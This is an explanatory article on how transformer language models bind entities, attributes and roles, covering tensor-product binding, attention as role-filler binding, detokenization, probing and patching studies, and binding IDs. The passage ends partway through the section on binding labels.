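# How transformer language models bind concepts and relations into coherent representations

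## The binding problem and the parts of a transformer that matter for it

"A green square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a green circle" mention the same colours and shapes but describe different scenes. To tell them apart, a reader has to register which colour goes with which shape. Binding means representing which items belong together, in addition to which items are present. A representation that records the concepts in a scene but not how they relate is called a bag of concepts. The binding problem is the question of how a brain or a neural network represents those relations as well.

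The binding problem arises for language models, neural networks that continue a text by predicting its next word, whenever a text mentions two things of the same kind. A model that reads "Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome" needs to pair each person with a city, because a list of the four names doesn't show where Bob lives. Alice and Bob are entities, the things the text describes, and living in Paris or Rome is an attribute, something the text says about them. For a relation such as "the doctor treats the patient", researchers speak of roles and fillers. A role is a place in the relation, such as the one who treats, and the filler is whoever occupies it, in this case the doctor. Almost all large language models are transformers, a design that removes one part of the binding problem and leaves another part to be solved through training.

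### From perception to neural networks

The binding problem comes from the psychology of vision. *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (Treisman and Schmidt, 1982) opens by observing that people who look at a vase of flowers see the rose as red, its leaves as green and the vase as gray, so they register which features belong together as well as the features themselves. Anne Treisman's feature integration theory, as summarised in *The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019), holds that an object's features stay unbound and interchangeable until attention reaches the object. The evidence was that people who briefly saw coloured shapes sometimes combined features from different shapes, reporting a green triangle, for example, when the display had held a green circle and a triangle of another colour.

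In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) attributed the poor generalisation of neural networks to a single cause, their inability to combine information spread across the network flexibly and as needed. They divided the problem into segregation (dividing raw input into entities), representation (keeping the information about each entity separate) and composition (using the entities to build new inferences). Segregation is comparatively easy in text because words arrive already separated. Representation is harder. If a network has one set of units for colours and another for shapes, a red apple beside a green pear activates the same units as a green apple beside a red pear. This ambiguity is known as the superposition catastrophe.

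The 2020 diagnosis was too sweeping as a claim about neural networks in general. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found a working binding mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they examined. But the catastrophe itself follows from arithmetic, so any binding mechanism has to get around it somehow.

### The example in numbers

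Give each concept a vector of length one along its own axis:

$$\text{green}=(1,0,0,0),\quad \text{blue}=(0,1,0,0),\quad \text{square}=(0,0,1,0),\quad \text{circle}=(0,0,0,1)$$

Representing a scene as the sum of its concept vectors loses track of which concepts belong together. If green, blue, square and circle each have their own coordinate, a green square and a blue circle add up to (1,1,1,1), and so do a blue square and a green circle. No decoder can recover the pairing from that vector, and longer or better-designed concept vectors would not help, because the order and grouping of terms never affect a sum. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko et al., 2021) expresses this as (a + b) + (c + d) = (a + c) + (b + d). *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara,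 which has the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck.

It is possible to say exactly how much has gone missing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, describe a scene by two lists. The feature code *F* records which features are present, and the object code *O* records which objects are present, each object being a particular conjunction of features. The binding information in a representation *Z*, beyond what features alone explain, is then

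$$I(O;Z\mid F)=I(O;Z)-I(F;Z)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. Suppose a scene is one of the two above, with equal odds. The feature code is the same either way, and the object code differs, so there is exactly one bit of binding information to be had. The sum contains none of it.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave the classic remedy, which is to multiply before adding. The tensor product of a filler vector *f* and a role vector *r* is the table of all products of a component of *f* with a component of *r*, and a whole structure is the sum of such tables, one for each binding. Let colours be the fillers and shapes the roles. Two components each are enough: green and square are (1,0), blue and circle are (0,1). With colours as rows and shapes as columns, the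 two scenes become

$$\text{green}\otimes\text{square}+\text{blue}\otimes\text{circle}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{blue}\otimes\text{square}+\text{green}\otimes\text{circle}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The tables differ, so they contain the missing bit. Multiplying a table by the square vector reads out the square's color, a step called unbinding. The first table gives (1,0), which is green, and the second gives (0,1), which is blue.

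Roles prevent the catastrophe only if they identify the individual object or the partner, not just the type of thing. If the roles had been "colour" and "shape", the two scenes would still have looked the same, since both put green and blue in the colour role and square and circle in the shape role. Smolensky gives an example with letters. If the roles are "first position" and "second position", the pairs *ab* and *cd*, stored together, look just like *ad* and *cb*. The confusion disappears if *a* instead fills the role "stands before *b*".

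Tensor products are expensive. Dimensions multiply, so two vectors of a thousand numbers need a table of a million, and a relation among three participants needs a billion. They are also exact only under a condition. If the role vectors are linearly independent, then for each role there is an unbinding vector that returns its filler with no error, but there cannot be more independent roles than the role vectors have components. A simpler procedure uses the role vector itself as the cue, and there the fillers leak into one another in proportion to the overlap of their roles. Tilt the circle vector towards the square, to (0.6, 0.8), and ask the first scene for the colour of the square: the answer is green plus 0.6 of blue. (The exact unbinding vector in this case is (1, −0.75), which has no overlap with the tilted circle and returns pure green.)

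Smolensky derived an expected overlap of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi(N-1))}$ between role vectors drawn at random in *N* dimensions. At 1,000 dimensions the overlap is 0.025, so the leaks from other bindings add up to the size of the right answer at about 40 bindings. At 4,000 dimensions, this happens at about 80 bindings. Capacity grows only as the square root of the dimension, although Smolensky considered his estimate very conservative because leaks of opposite sign partly cancel.

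Vector-symbolic architectures avoid the million-number table by binding two vectors into a third of the same length. In one such architecture, the vectors consist of random +1s and −1s, and binding multiplies them component by component. Our scene is then green∘square + blue∘circle. Multiplying this sum by square turns the first term back into green, because each component of square times itself is 1, and turns the second into square∘blue∘circle, which resembles no colour. The result is green plus noise, and a clean-up step picks the nearest vector from a stored list. This works because, although a space of *D* dimensions holds only *D* exactly perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *D*, as Kleyko and colleagues explain. The noise rises with every pair added to the sum. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru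 and Yang, 2023) derives bounds on how many dimensions four common architectures need to perform simple set operations to a given accuracy.

There is a cheaper idea, which is to leave the concepts alone and hang a label on each. Let *L*₁ and *L*₂ be two further directions, and add *L*₁ to green and to square, *L*₂ to blue and to circle. Things that share a label belong together. One catch is easy to overlook: the labels are useless if everything then goes into a single sum. Both scenes would come to (1,1,1,1,2,2), with two copies of each label and no sign of who wore which. Labels work only if the four labelled vectors stay separate:

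$$(1,0,0,0,1,0),\quad(0,0,1,0,1,0),\quad(0,1,0,0,0,1),\quad(0,0,0,1,0,1)$$

In this list, green and square have the same last two components, whereas in the other scene green and circle would. Labelling adds one dimension per pair, or fewer if the labels can be nearly perpendicular, while the tensor product multiplies dimensions. But labelling needs a separate vector for every item and a mechanism that can compare labels across vectors. Interference also takes a different form, with two pairs becoming confusable when their labels point in similar directions. Feng and Steinhardt found labels of this kind, called binding IDs, in trained models.

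### What a transformer does with a sentence

A transformer provides separate vectors and a way to compare them. For example, a competent model continues "The square is green and the circle is blue, so the square is" with "green". The description below follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; suppose each word here is one token. Each token gets a vector from a table, several thousand numbers long in a large model. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. Its attention heads add information from other positions, and then its MLP (a small feed-forward network, short for multilayer perceptron) adds the result of a computation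 on what is now at that position:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attention}(x_1,\dots,x_i),\qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention term runs only up to position *i*, so in the models discussed here information travels only forward through the text. In our sentence, the position of "green" can receive information about the "square" that precedes it, but the position of the first "square" can't receive information about "green". In the phrase "a green square", "green" comes first, so its information can reach "square".

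An attention head turns the vector at each position into three shorter ones by multiplying it with learned matrices. The query *q* expresses what the position is looking for, the key *k* what it offers to others that look, and the value *v* what it hands over if chosen. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* depends on how well the query matches the key:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j'\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_jW_O$$

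Here $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in a key, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes the result back into the residual stream. The exponentials, which together with the division are called softmax, make the weights change steeply with the match. At the last "is" in our sentence, the model has to produce a colour. If we ignore every position except "green" and "blue", a head whose scaled match is 4 with "green" and 0 with "blue" takes 98 per cent of its output from "green". If the matches are 1 and 0, it takes 73 per cent from "green" and 27 per cent from "blue", so its output mixes the two colours.

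The MLP multiplies the vector at each position by one matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of the MLP as a memory, in which the columns of the first matrix detect patterns in the residual stream and the rows of the second supply what to add when a pattern occurs. Because the MLP processes each position separately, it cannot combine information from different positions, but it can respond to a combination that attention has already brought to one position. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

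The transformer therefore avoids the superposition catastrophe at its input, because "green" and "blue" have separate vectors, as do the two occurrences of "square". For this reason, Greff and colleagues class self-attention among the methods that give each object its own slot. The remaining problem is retrieval. The final position must retrieve information from "green" and not "blue", although both are colour words and both follow "is". The word "green" doesn't itself indicate a square, so an earlier layer has to mark its vector as belonging with the square, and a later attention head has to match that mark.

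Huang and colleagues measured binding information in several vision transformers, which treat patches of an image much as language models treat words. The single token that summarises the whole image held less than half of the information about which features went together, while the full set of tokens for places in the image held nearly all of it. This gives some idea of how much the separate positions matter. The proportions may differ for text, but the result is what one would expect from the arithmetic when many objects have to share one vector.

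A single matrix can serve as the mark. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a layer that multiplies the previous token's vector by a matrix *A* and adds the result to the current token's vector, giving $t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$. The matrix makes "square" point in a different direction when it is the previous token than when it is the current one, so a later layer can read either. This scheme, called matrix binding, keeps the dimension fixed but loses some accuracy because each vector now carries twice as many features. The output of an attention head only approximates this form, because a head's matrix can pass on just a few dimensions, training does not force the matrices of different heads to write in separate directions, and nonlinear steps intervene.

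### Attention read as role-filler binding

The kinship between attention and the older binding schemes goes further. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, proposes to read the whole transformer as an approximate vector-symbolic architecture: keys and queries are roles, values are fillers, the attention weights perform a soft unbinding, and the residual stream is the sum that holds many bindings at once. The mathematics supports at least the middle of this. Drop the softmax from an attention head and its output for a query *q* is

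$$\sum_j (q\cdot k_j)\,v_j=\Big(\sum_j v_j\otimes k_j\Big)\,q$$

which is Smolensky's tensor product of fillers and roles, with the query as the cue. The leak is the same as well. With the tilted circle, whose overlap with the square was 0.6, the output would again be green plus 0.6 of blue. Softmax is what changes the picture. Scale the two matches up to 10 and 6, and the wrong colour has only $e^{-4}$, or 0.018, times the weight of the right one. A head with large enough scores can therefore tell apart roles that a plain tensor product would blur.

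Dhayalkar argues that attention comes close to true binding only when the keys are nearly perpendicular to one another, each query puts most of its weight on a few positions, and normalisation keeps the vectors at comparable lengths. Real models meet these conditions unevenly. Heads often serve several purposes, some spread their attention widely, and the layers keep mixing context into every position, so roles and fillers become hard to tell apart.

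This is best taken as an analogy. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so its suggestion that interference between bindings causes mix-ups of variables in a model's reasoning is a hypothesis to test. The two systems also store pairs differently. A vector-symbolic memory packs all its pairs into one vector, which introduces noise, while a transformer keeps a key and a value for every position, so its memory use grows with the text. Within a single position, though, the residual stream is a sum, and when one token has to carry information about several pairs, the information about which items belong together can again be lost.

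### What counts as binding, and how to test for it

A model can give the right answer without having bound anything. Reuther and colleagues mention that people may avoid some conjunction errors in daily life because they know what to expect, for instance that grass is green. Language models have learned many such associations too. If a story has green grass and a red barn, a model could give the colour of the grass from co-occurrence alone, because "grass" and "green" often appear together in text. The same method would fail if the story had red grass and a green barn. Tests of binding therefore use arbitrary pairings and swap them from one text to the next, so that general knowledge favours neither answer.

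Binding also differs from recalling facts. A model stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France in its weights, the numbers that training fixes and that stay the same for every text. If a new story says that Alice lives in France, the model must represent that in its activations, the internal vectors it computes afresh for each text. Feng and Steinhardt's main task requires both binding and recall. Their contexts say, for example, that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and then ask for Bob's city. The model has to bind Bob to Thailand and recall that Thailand's capital is Bangkok. A model that answers "Paris" has recalled France's capital correctly but bound Bob to the wrong country.

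To look at bindings directly, researchers have to examine the activations, and they do so with three main tools.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors. One could collect the vector at "green" from thousands of sentences like the one above and train a probe to predict which shape the text called green. Huang and colleagues use the loss of such probes to estimate binding information. They subtract a probe's average loss from the initial uncertainty about the objects. Because that loss cannot fall below the true remaining uncertainty, the estimate may be too low but not too high. This guarantee is weaker for the version that subtracts feature information, which depends on a second probe whose errors can raise the estimate. A probe can show that the information is present in the vectors, but not whether the model uses it.

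An interchange intervention, also known as patching, addresses that second question. The experimenter replaces an internal vector in one run of the model with the matching vector from another run and watches what changes. Feng and Steinhardt's procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on one text, say "The square is green and the circle is blue", and save its activations.
2. Run it on another, "The square is red and the circle is yellow".
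3. Overwrite the activations at "green" in the first run with those at "red" from the second, and leave all the others as they were.
4. Ask about each shape.

If the model's answer for the square is still green, the vectors at that position did not affect the answer. If its answers are now red for the square and blue for the circle, the vectors carried the colour, and the colour was still linked to the square after the swap. The other activations are held fixed because the new vector would otherwise alter every later position and make the result hard to interpret. The method also helps to find the layers where binding happens. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (2026) uses it to find where a model that takes both images and text consolidates the pairing of objects with attributes, when the description is in one language and the question in another.

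Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to change what the model does. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the activations of first-listed and second-listed items. When they added this difference to one item's activations and subtracted it from the other's, the model swapped its answers. Random vectors used the same way changed almost nothing. Without that control, the result would have been much weaker evidence, because adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb a network.

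The best direction for probing a concept may not be the best for steering. Wattenberg and Viégas show how matrix binding could cause this mismatch. If each token's vector contains its own features and a transformed copy of its neighbour's, one concept has two directions in the same vector. A probe may detect the concept very accurately from the copy while the model's next word depends mainly on the original, so steering along the probe's direction has little effect. The argument is theoretical, but they cite several reports of such mismatches in trained models.

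### Coherence

Researchers use the term "coherence" loosely. Greff and colleagues call object representations coherent when, roughly, they are stable over time. Dhayalkar uses the word for operations that work together, for a consistent record of a partial proof and, in "coherence regularization", for a training penalty that keeps vectors from overlapping. Kleyko and colleagues cite "inferential coherence" as one of the properties that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn found lacking in neural networks in their 1988 critique.

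Coherence here means that a model's bindings agree across positions, layers and ways of asking. A model that answers "green" when asked for the colour of the square, but "the circle" when asked which shape is green, is incoherent because its binding works in only one direction. A model is also incoherent if its middle layers pair the square with green while its later layers pair it with blue. A coherent model can still be wrong, for example if it has swapped the colours of two shapes and answers consistently with the swap however the question is phrased.

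## How words, phrases and roles are assembled from layer to layer

In the sentence "The lawyer from Calgary saved the author", Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, receives "Calgary" as three tokens, "Cal", "g" and "ary", none of which means anything alone. The model has to join them before it can associate any information with the city. It also has to link "saved" to "lawyer", although "Calgary" is closer, and represent the sentence differently from "The author saved the lawyer from Calgary", which contains the same words.

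Transformers usually join the pieces of a word within the first few layers. After that, the order is much looser than the textbook sequence of grammar first, then meaning.

### From pieces to words

Researchers call the joining of word pieces detokenization. The term goes back to a 2022 study. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), that study found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the model received the word as "Libert" and "arian".

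In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 distinguishes real words from strings that look like words. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. At each layer they classified the vector at the last token as word or nonword by its four nearest neighbours. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, climbed between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 per cent at layer 13 of 32. The same classifier reached only 61 per cent at the second-to-last token, so the higher accuracy at the last token probably does not just reflect which tokens often occur together.

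To test whether a model's vectors identify a specific word, and not just that the tokens form a word, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at a word's last token, inserted it into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the full multi-token word 64 per cent of the time. It never produced about 23 per cent of the words, whichever layer the vector came from. The team also artificially split words that normally form one token and compared the last piece's vector with the model's input vocabulary. In this test, matches became common only from layer 8 and peaked around layer 15. The layer at which a word is "complete" therefore depends partly on the test used.

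Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, identified the components that join the pieces of a split word. They ran each word through Llama 2 twice, once as its usual single token and once split in two, and measured how similar the two resulting vectors were near the top of the network. The result depends heavily on where the word is split. After "ad" plus "vanced", the model predicts sensible continuations such as "technology", but after "advance" plus "d" it predicts "raft", as if the "d" had begun a new word.

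They then paired successful splits with failed ones. "Po" plus "or" gives a good representation of "poor", while "err" plus "or" gives a bad one of "error". The second piece is the same in both, so any difference between the two runs at that piece must come through attention. Patching the attention output of Layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the result 53 per cent of the way to a successful "poor", on average over such pairs. With pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", patching attention had almost no effect, while patching the output of the same layer's MLP closed 53 per cent of the gap. Attention brings information about the earlier piece to the later one, and the MLP combines the two. The attention patch closed only 6 per cent of the gap for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a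 cat", against 51 per cent for split words on a comparable measure, so the attention step is more than general mixing between neighbours.

The two teams disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe an inner lexicon, a store of words in the MLP weights from which the model retrieves the whole word. For 85 per cent of the words they examined, an MLP added the word's concept to the residual stream before the word became readable there. Busigin and Pinter argue against a discrete lookup because representation quality changed smoothly, with no threshold, as they scaled the MLP's output up and down. That test looks too weak to settle the matter, because scaling a vector fetched from a lookup table would also give a smooth curve.

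The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but its depth varied with how a model represents word order. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention heads direct access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. Longer words also take more layers. In Llama 2, two-piece words were mostly complete by Layer 2 and six-piece words by Layer 6, with the middle pieces relaying information from the first. The study covers only words that also have a single-token form for comparison, which excludes names like "Calgary" in Llama 2.

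### From names to known things

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 and Llama 3 to recover nearby tokens from a hidden vector. At most positions, the probes could still recover the current token and the one before it well into the network. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy for both tokens fell sharply in the early layers. The same drop occurred at the last token of words made up of several tokens.

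The team calls this erasure and interprets it as a sign that the model replaces a word's spelling with a representation of the thing named. "Erasure" may be too strong, because a failed linear probe shows only that the information is no longer in the form the probe was trained to read. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 could often regenerate every piece of a word from the vector at its last token. Feucht and colleagues also used the drop in probe accuracy to list a model's implicit vocabulary. For Llama 2, about 45 per cent of the sequences they recovered from Wikipedia were multi-token words or named entities. For Llama 3 the figure was 5 per cent, partly because its larger token vocabulary already covers many whole words. The method missed most words and names in both models.

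An entity's representation naturally forms at its last token, because at "Space" the model has not yet processed the next token, which could be "Needle" or "Jam". According to Feucht and colleagues, Mor Geva and co-authors found in 2023 that information about an entity gathers at its last token in early layers, a stage called subject enrichment. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the added information to the MLPs. In the example, the vector at "ary" would come to carry facts that the sentence doesn't mention, such as that Calgary is in Canada. However, enrichment supplies only facts stored in the weights, which do not include the fact that this lawyer saved this author.

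A description can activate the same internal representation as a name. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, to "the colored bridge in SF" and to mentions in other languages. When Anthropic's researchers amplified this direction, the model brought conversations on any topic back to the bridge, so the direction influences the model's output.

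Once a subject's vector holds such facts, a later step has to select the relevant one. For some relations a linear map is a good approximation of that step, as Evan Hernandez and co-authors found in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2024):

$$o \approx W_r\,s + b_r$$

Here *s* is the subject's vector partway through the network, and *o* is the vector from which the model produces its answer. The matrix $W_r$ and offset $b_r$ are specific to the relation and the same for every subject. A map for "is in the country of" would take Calgary to Canada and Nairobi to Kenya. This kind of map does not fit some other relations well, so it cannot be a general account of how models represent relations.

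Models also carry information about the type of relation between words. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) used linear probes at each layer to tell relation types apart. It found that accuracy improved with model size, while the order of difficulty among relation types stayed the same. Interventions on the relevant features had strong effects in Llama 3.1 and weaker, less stable effects in smaller models. These were effects on what the probes detected, and it is still unknown whether they carry over to the text a model generates.

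### Whether grammar comes before meaning

The idea of a fixed order comes from research on BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that lets each token draw on the words after it as well as those before. In 2019, researchers probed BERT for the steps of a traditional language-processing pipeline and found them in the expected sequence: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). That year, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning also reported a probe that recovered the tree structure of sentences from a model's vectors.

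Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) later questioned whether layer depth was the right way to explain BERT at all. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, they used a probe that also accounted for token position, training round and random seed, and found stronger regularities than the one with layer depth. According to *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), this line of research has largely stopped because its methods could not disentangle their results, and it rarely extended beyond BERT.

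Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, returned to the question with DeepSeek-V3, a model of 671 billion parameters. For each of about 2,000 short sentences they computed two averages. One covered other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. The other covered translations of the sentence into six languages. Averaging keeps what the sentences in a group share and blurs the rest, so the first average mostly reflects grammar and the second mostly meaning. To remove the grammar from a sentence vector *X*, they subtracted the part of it that points along the grammar average *S*:

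$$X' = X-\frac{X\cdot S}{|S|^2}\,S$$

They measured similarity on a scale where 0 means two sets of vectors are unrelated and 1 means their nearest neighbours coincide. Sentences with matching grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the last layer. Meaning therefore builds up later than grammar, but grammar persists alongside it.

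Grammar and meaning are also partly separable. A linear classifier identified a sentence's grammatical template 85 per cent of the time at its best layer. Removing the meaning average left that figure unchanged, while removing the grammar average cut it to 10 per cent. A search for each sentence's paraphrase ranked the right one in the top three 85 per cent of the time, which fell to 66 per cent when the meaning average was removed. Removing the grammar average raised the search's success rate from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered the neighbour-based similarity of paraphrases.

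None of this tests whether a model binds concepts to their roles. "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" have the same grammatical template, so identifying the template doesn't show who saved whom. A model may be able to find a paraphrase among 2,000 mostly unrelated sentences just by recognising which things each sentence mentions, without representing how they are related.

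There is little evidence for sharp stages. *Model Internal Sleuthing*, a 2025 study of 25 models, found that probes recovered a word's identity best in early layers but could recover inflection, such as tense or number, throughout the network. Acevedo and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, the phase of high paraphrase similarity starts earlier than in DeepSeek-V3 and is followed by a dip. Detokenization also depends on position encoding. "Early" and "middle" therefore describe tendencies whose boundaries vary from model to model.

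Grammar also emerges before meaning during training. Acevedo and colleagues examined training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models that researchers use to study learning. Very early in training, the grammar averages accounted for up to about half of the squared length of sentence vectors. The share of the meaning averages grew later.

### Heads that link one word to another

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) offers a possible reason for the delay. The training signal that reaches a head's score for the correct token is proportional to the attention weight the head already gives that token. Early in training, heads come to attend mostly to frequent tokens such as "=" and ";". If such a token scores 6 higher than the correct one, the correct token gets a weight of about $e^{-6}$, or 0.0025, and the signal that should strengthen the link almost vanishes. When Zhao and Du suppressed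 the training signal from punctuation and other syntactic tokens, a small transformer trained on artificial code learned links between variables sooner.

They then looked for such links in two full-sized models. They used code because a program's syntax tree shows exactly where the code defines each variable. They scored every head by its average attention from a variable's use to its definition, and a few heads stood out. They then hid a variable name in a piece of code and asked the model to fill it in while masking either the eight highest-scoring heads or eight random ones.

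| Model and language | No heads masked | Top eight masked | Eight random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 |

Masking the top eight heads did more harm than masking random heads in every case. The difference is least convincing for Llama on Python, where masking random heads lowered the score by 0.040 and masking the selected ones lowered it by 0.070, so much of that damage may come from losing any eight heads. The other three comparisons show a clearer difference. But Qwen kept more than 95 per cent of its score without its top eight heads, so it must have other ways of finding the variable.

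The masking experiment was necessary because an attention pattern alone does not show what a head does. Attention weights show only where a head reads from, and what it writes also depends on the value vectors and the output matrix. Suppose a head at "saved" puts 98 per cent of its attention on "lawyer". With the same attention weights, it might copy the lawyer's identity, copy only the fact that the noun is singular, or write a vector too small to have much effect on later layers.

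Busigin and Pinter studied detokenization by patching the parts of Layer 1 attention separately. Replacing the queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing, while the value vectors at the first piece accounted for nearly the whole effect. Presumably, the heads attended to the previous piece in both runs but received different information from it. Masking is also limited, because it shows that a head matters but not what information it passes on.

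### Who did what to whom

Linguists use the term thematic roles for roles such as agent (the one who acts) and patient (the one acted upon). In the example, the lawyer is the agent and the author is the patient. Grammar helps to assign these roles but does not determine them, since the subject of "The author was saved by the lawyer" is the patient.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 94 base sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". They measured whether each sentence's vector was closer to that of its passive version, which keeps the roles, or to that of "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses them. The reversed sentence was closer in all four models, but people who rated the same sentences judged the passive version more similar.

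A measure of overall similarity could miss role information that occupies only a small subspace, so the team ran a second experiment with 1,200 sentences about giving, written in twelve constructions. They trained a classifier on hidden states to judge whether two sentences assigned the same roles, then tested it on constructions left out of its training data. Accuracy mostly stayed below 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. At the best layer, which was in GPT-2, accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions were held out, so whatever the classifier learned there did not generalise well.

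Attention weights did much better. The best head in BERT gave an accuracy of 0.79, and in most constructions the verb in that head attended more to the agent than to the patient, whichever came first. For comparison, about 70 per cent of the human participants rated sentences with matching roles as more similar. Denning and colleagues tested heads only in BERT, since their method needs attention in both directions. They did not intervene on any head, so the result shows that the weights reflect roles, but not that BERT uses that head to work them out.

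The weak result for hidden states is also limited in scope, because Denning and colleagues represented each sentence mainly by one vector, taken at the final full stop or at BERT's summary token. A model could store the roles at "lawyer" and "author" and retrieve them only when later text requires them. They also tried averaging over all tokens, with similar results, but averaging adds the vectors together and can lose which word has which role.

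In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four very small models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters outside the embeddings, on Wikipedia text. They then froze the transformer layers and trained a linear output, which reads each position separately, to mark the answer to questions such as "Who took a walk?" The F1 score, which measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones, rose from 36 per cent in the smallest model to 45 per cent in the largest, compared with 24 to 26 per cent for untrained models of the same design. Training all the weights on the task gave 45 to 66 per cent. Ordinary next-word training thus yields some usable role information, but in the larger models it brings less than half of the improvement over untrained models that full training on the task can bring. The scores for the frozen models also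 slightly overstate what next-word training contributes, because the token embeddings could still adapt to the task.

Griffiths and Musolesi also removed neurons that responded selectively to one role. Removing the agent-selective neurons hurt the smaller models' performance, but in the larger models those neurons appeared to interfere with the task. A neuron's selectivity for agents is therefore a poor predictor of whether removing it will hurt performance.

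Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) provide causal evidence on roles in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*. They gave Pythia models and a Llama model, all of up to about a billion parameters, pairs of prompts that called for different roles. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" calls for a goal like "office", while the same words ending in "with the" call for an instrument like "truck". They then estimated how much each connection between attention heads and MLPs contributed to the right continuation. In the largest Pythia model, twenty components accounted for 89 to 92 per cent of the measured contribution, and different roles relied on largely different components.

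The concentration is less striking than it sounds because the study counted contributions only over the 200 strongest connections, which involve just 31 to 36 components by the end of training. The eight roles it covered are also easier to identify than agent and patient, which it did not include. "To" and "with" come immediately before the missing noun and strongly indicate its role, whereas no word next to "lawyer" shows whether the lawyer saved someone or was saved.

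## Binding by a shared label

If a model keeps information about who did what at the separate words, it has to give those words labels that later tokens can match. Feng and Steinhardt propose that models use labels called binding IDs. In their main example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. On their account, the model adds one label to its vectors for "Alice" and "France" and a different label to its vectors for "Bob" and "Thailand". When asked for Bob's city, the model retrieves the country whose label matches Bob's and recalls its capital.

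The hypothesis also implies that only the country and its label in the vector at "France" affect the answer, so the vector should not encode that Alice in particular lives there.

### The labels as vectors

Number the pairs from zero, so that Alice and France form pair 0 and Bob and Thailand form pair 1. Write $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ for the vector at entity *e* in pair *k*, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ for the vector at attribute *a* in the same pair. The additive form of the hypothesis is

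$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

The *f* terms hold the content and depend only on the person or country. The *b* terms are the labels and depend only on the pair's number. The two labels of a pair, $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$, need not be the same vector, as long as later layers treat them as a match.

No experiment can measure the labels themselves, because adding a constant to every label and subtracting it from every content vector would leave the sums unchanged. Differences between labels are measurable, since the content cancels:

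$$\Delta_A(k)=b_A(k)-b_A(0)=\Gamma_A(a,k)-\Gamma_A(a,0)$$

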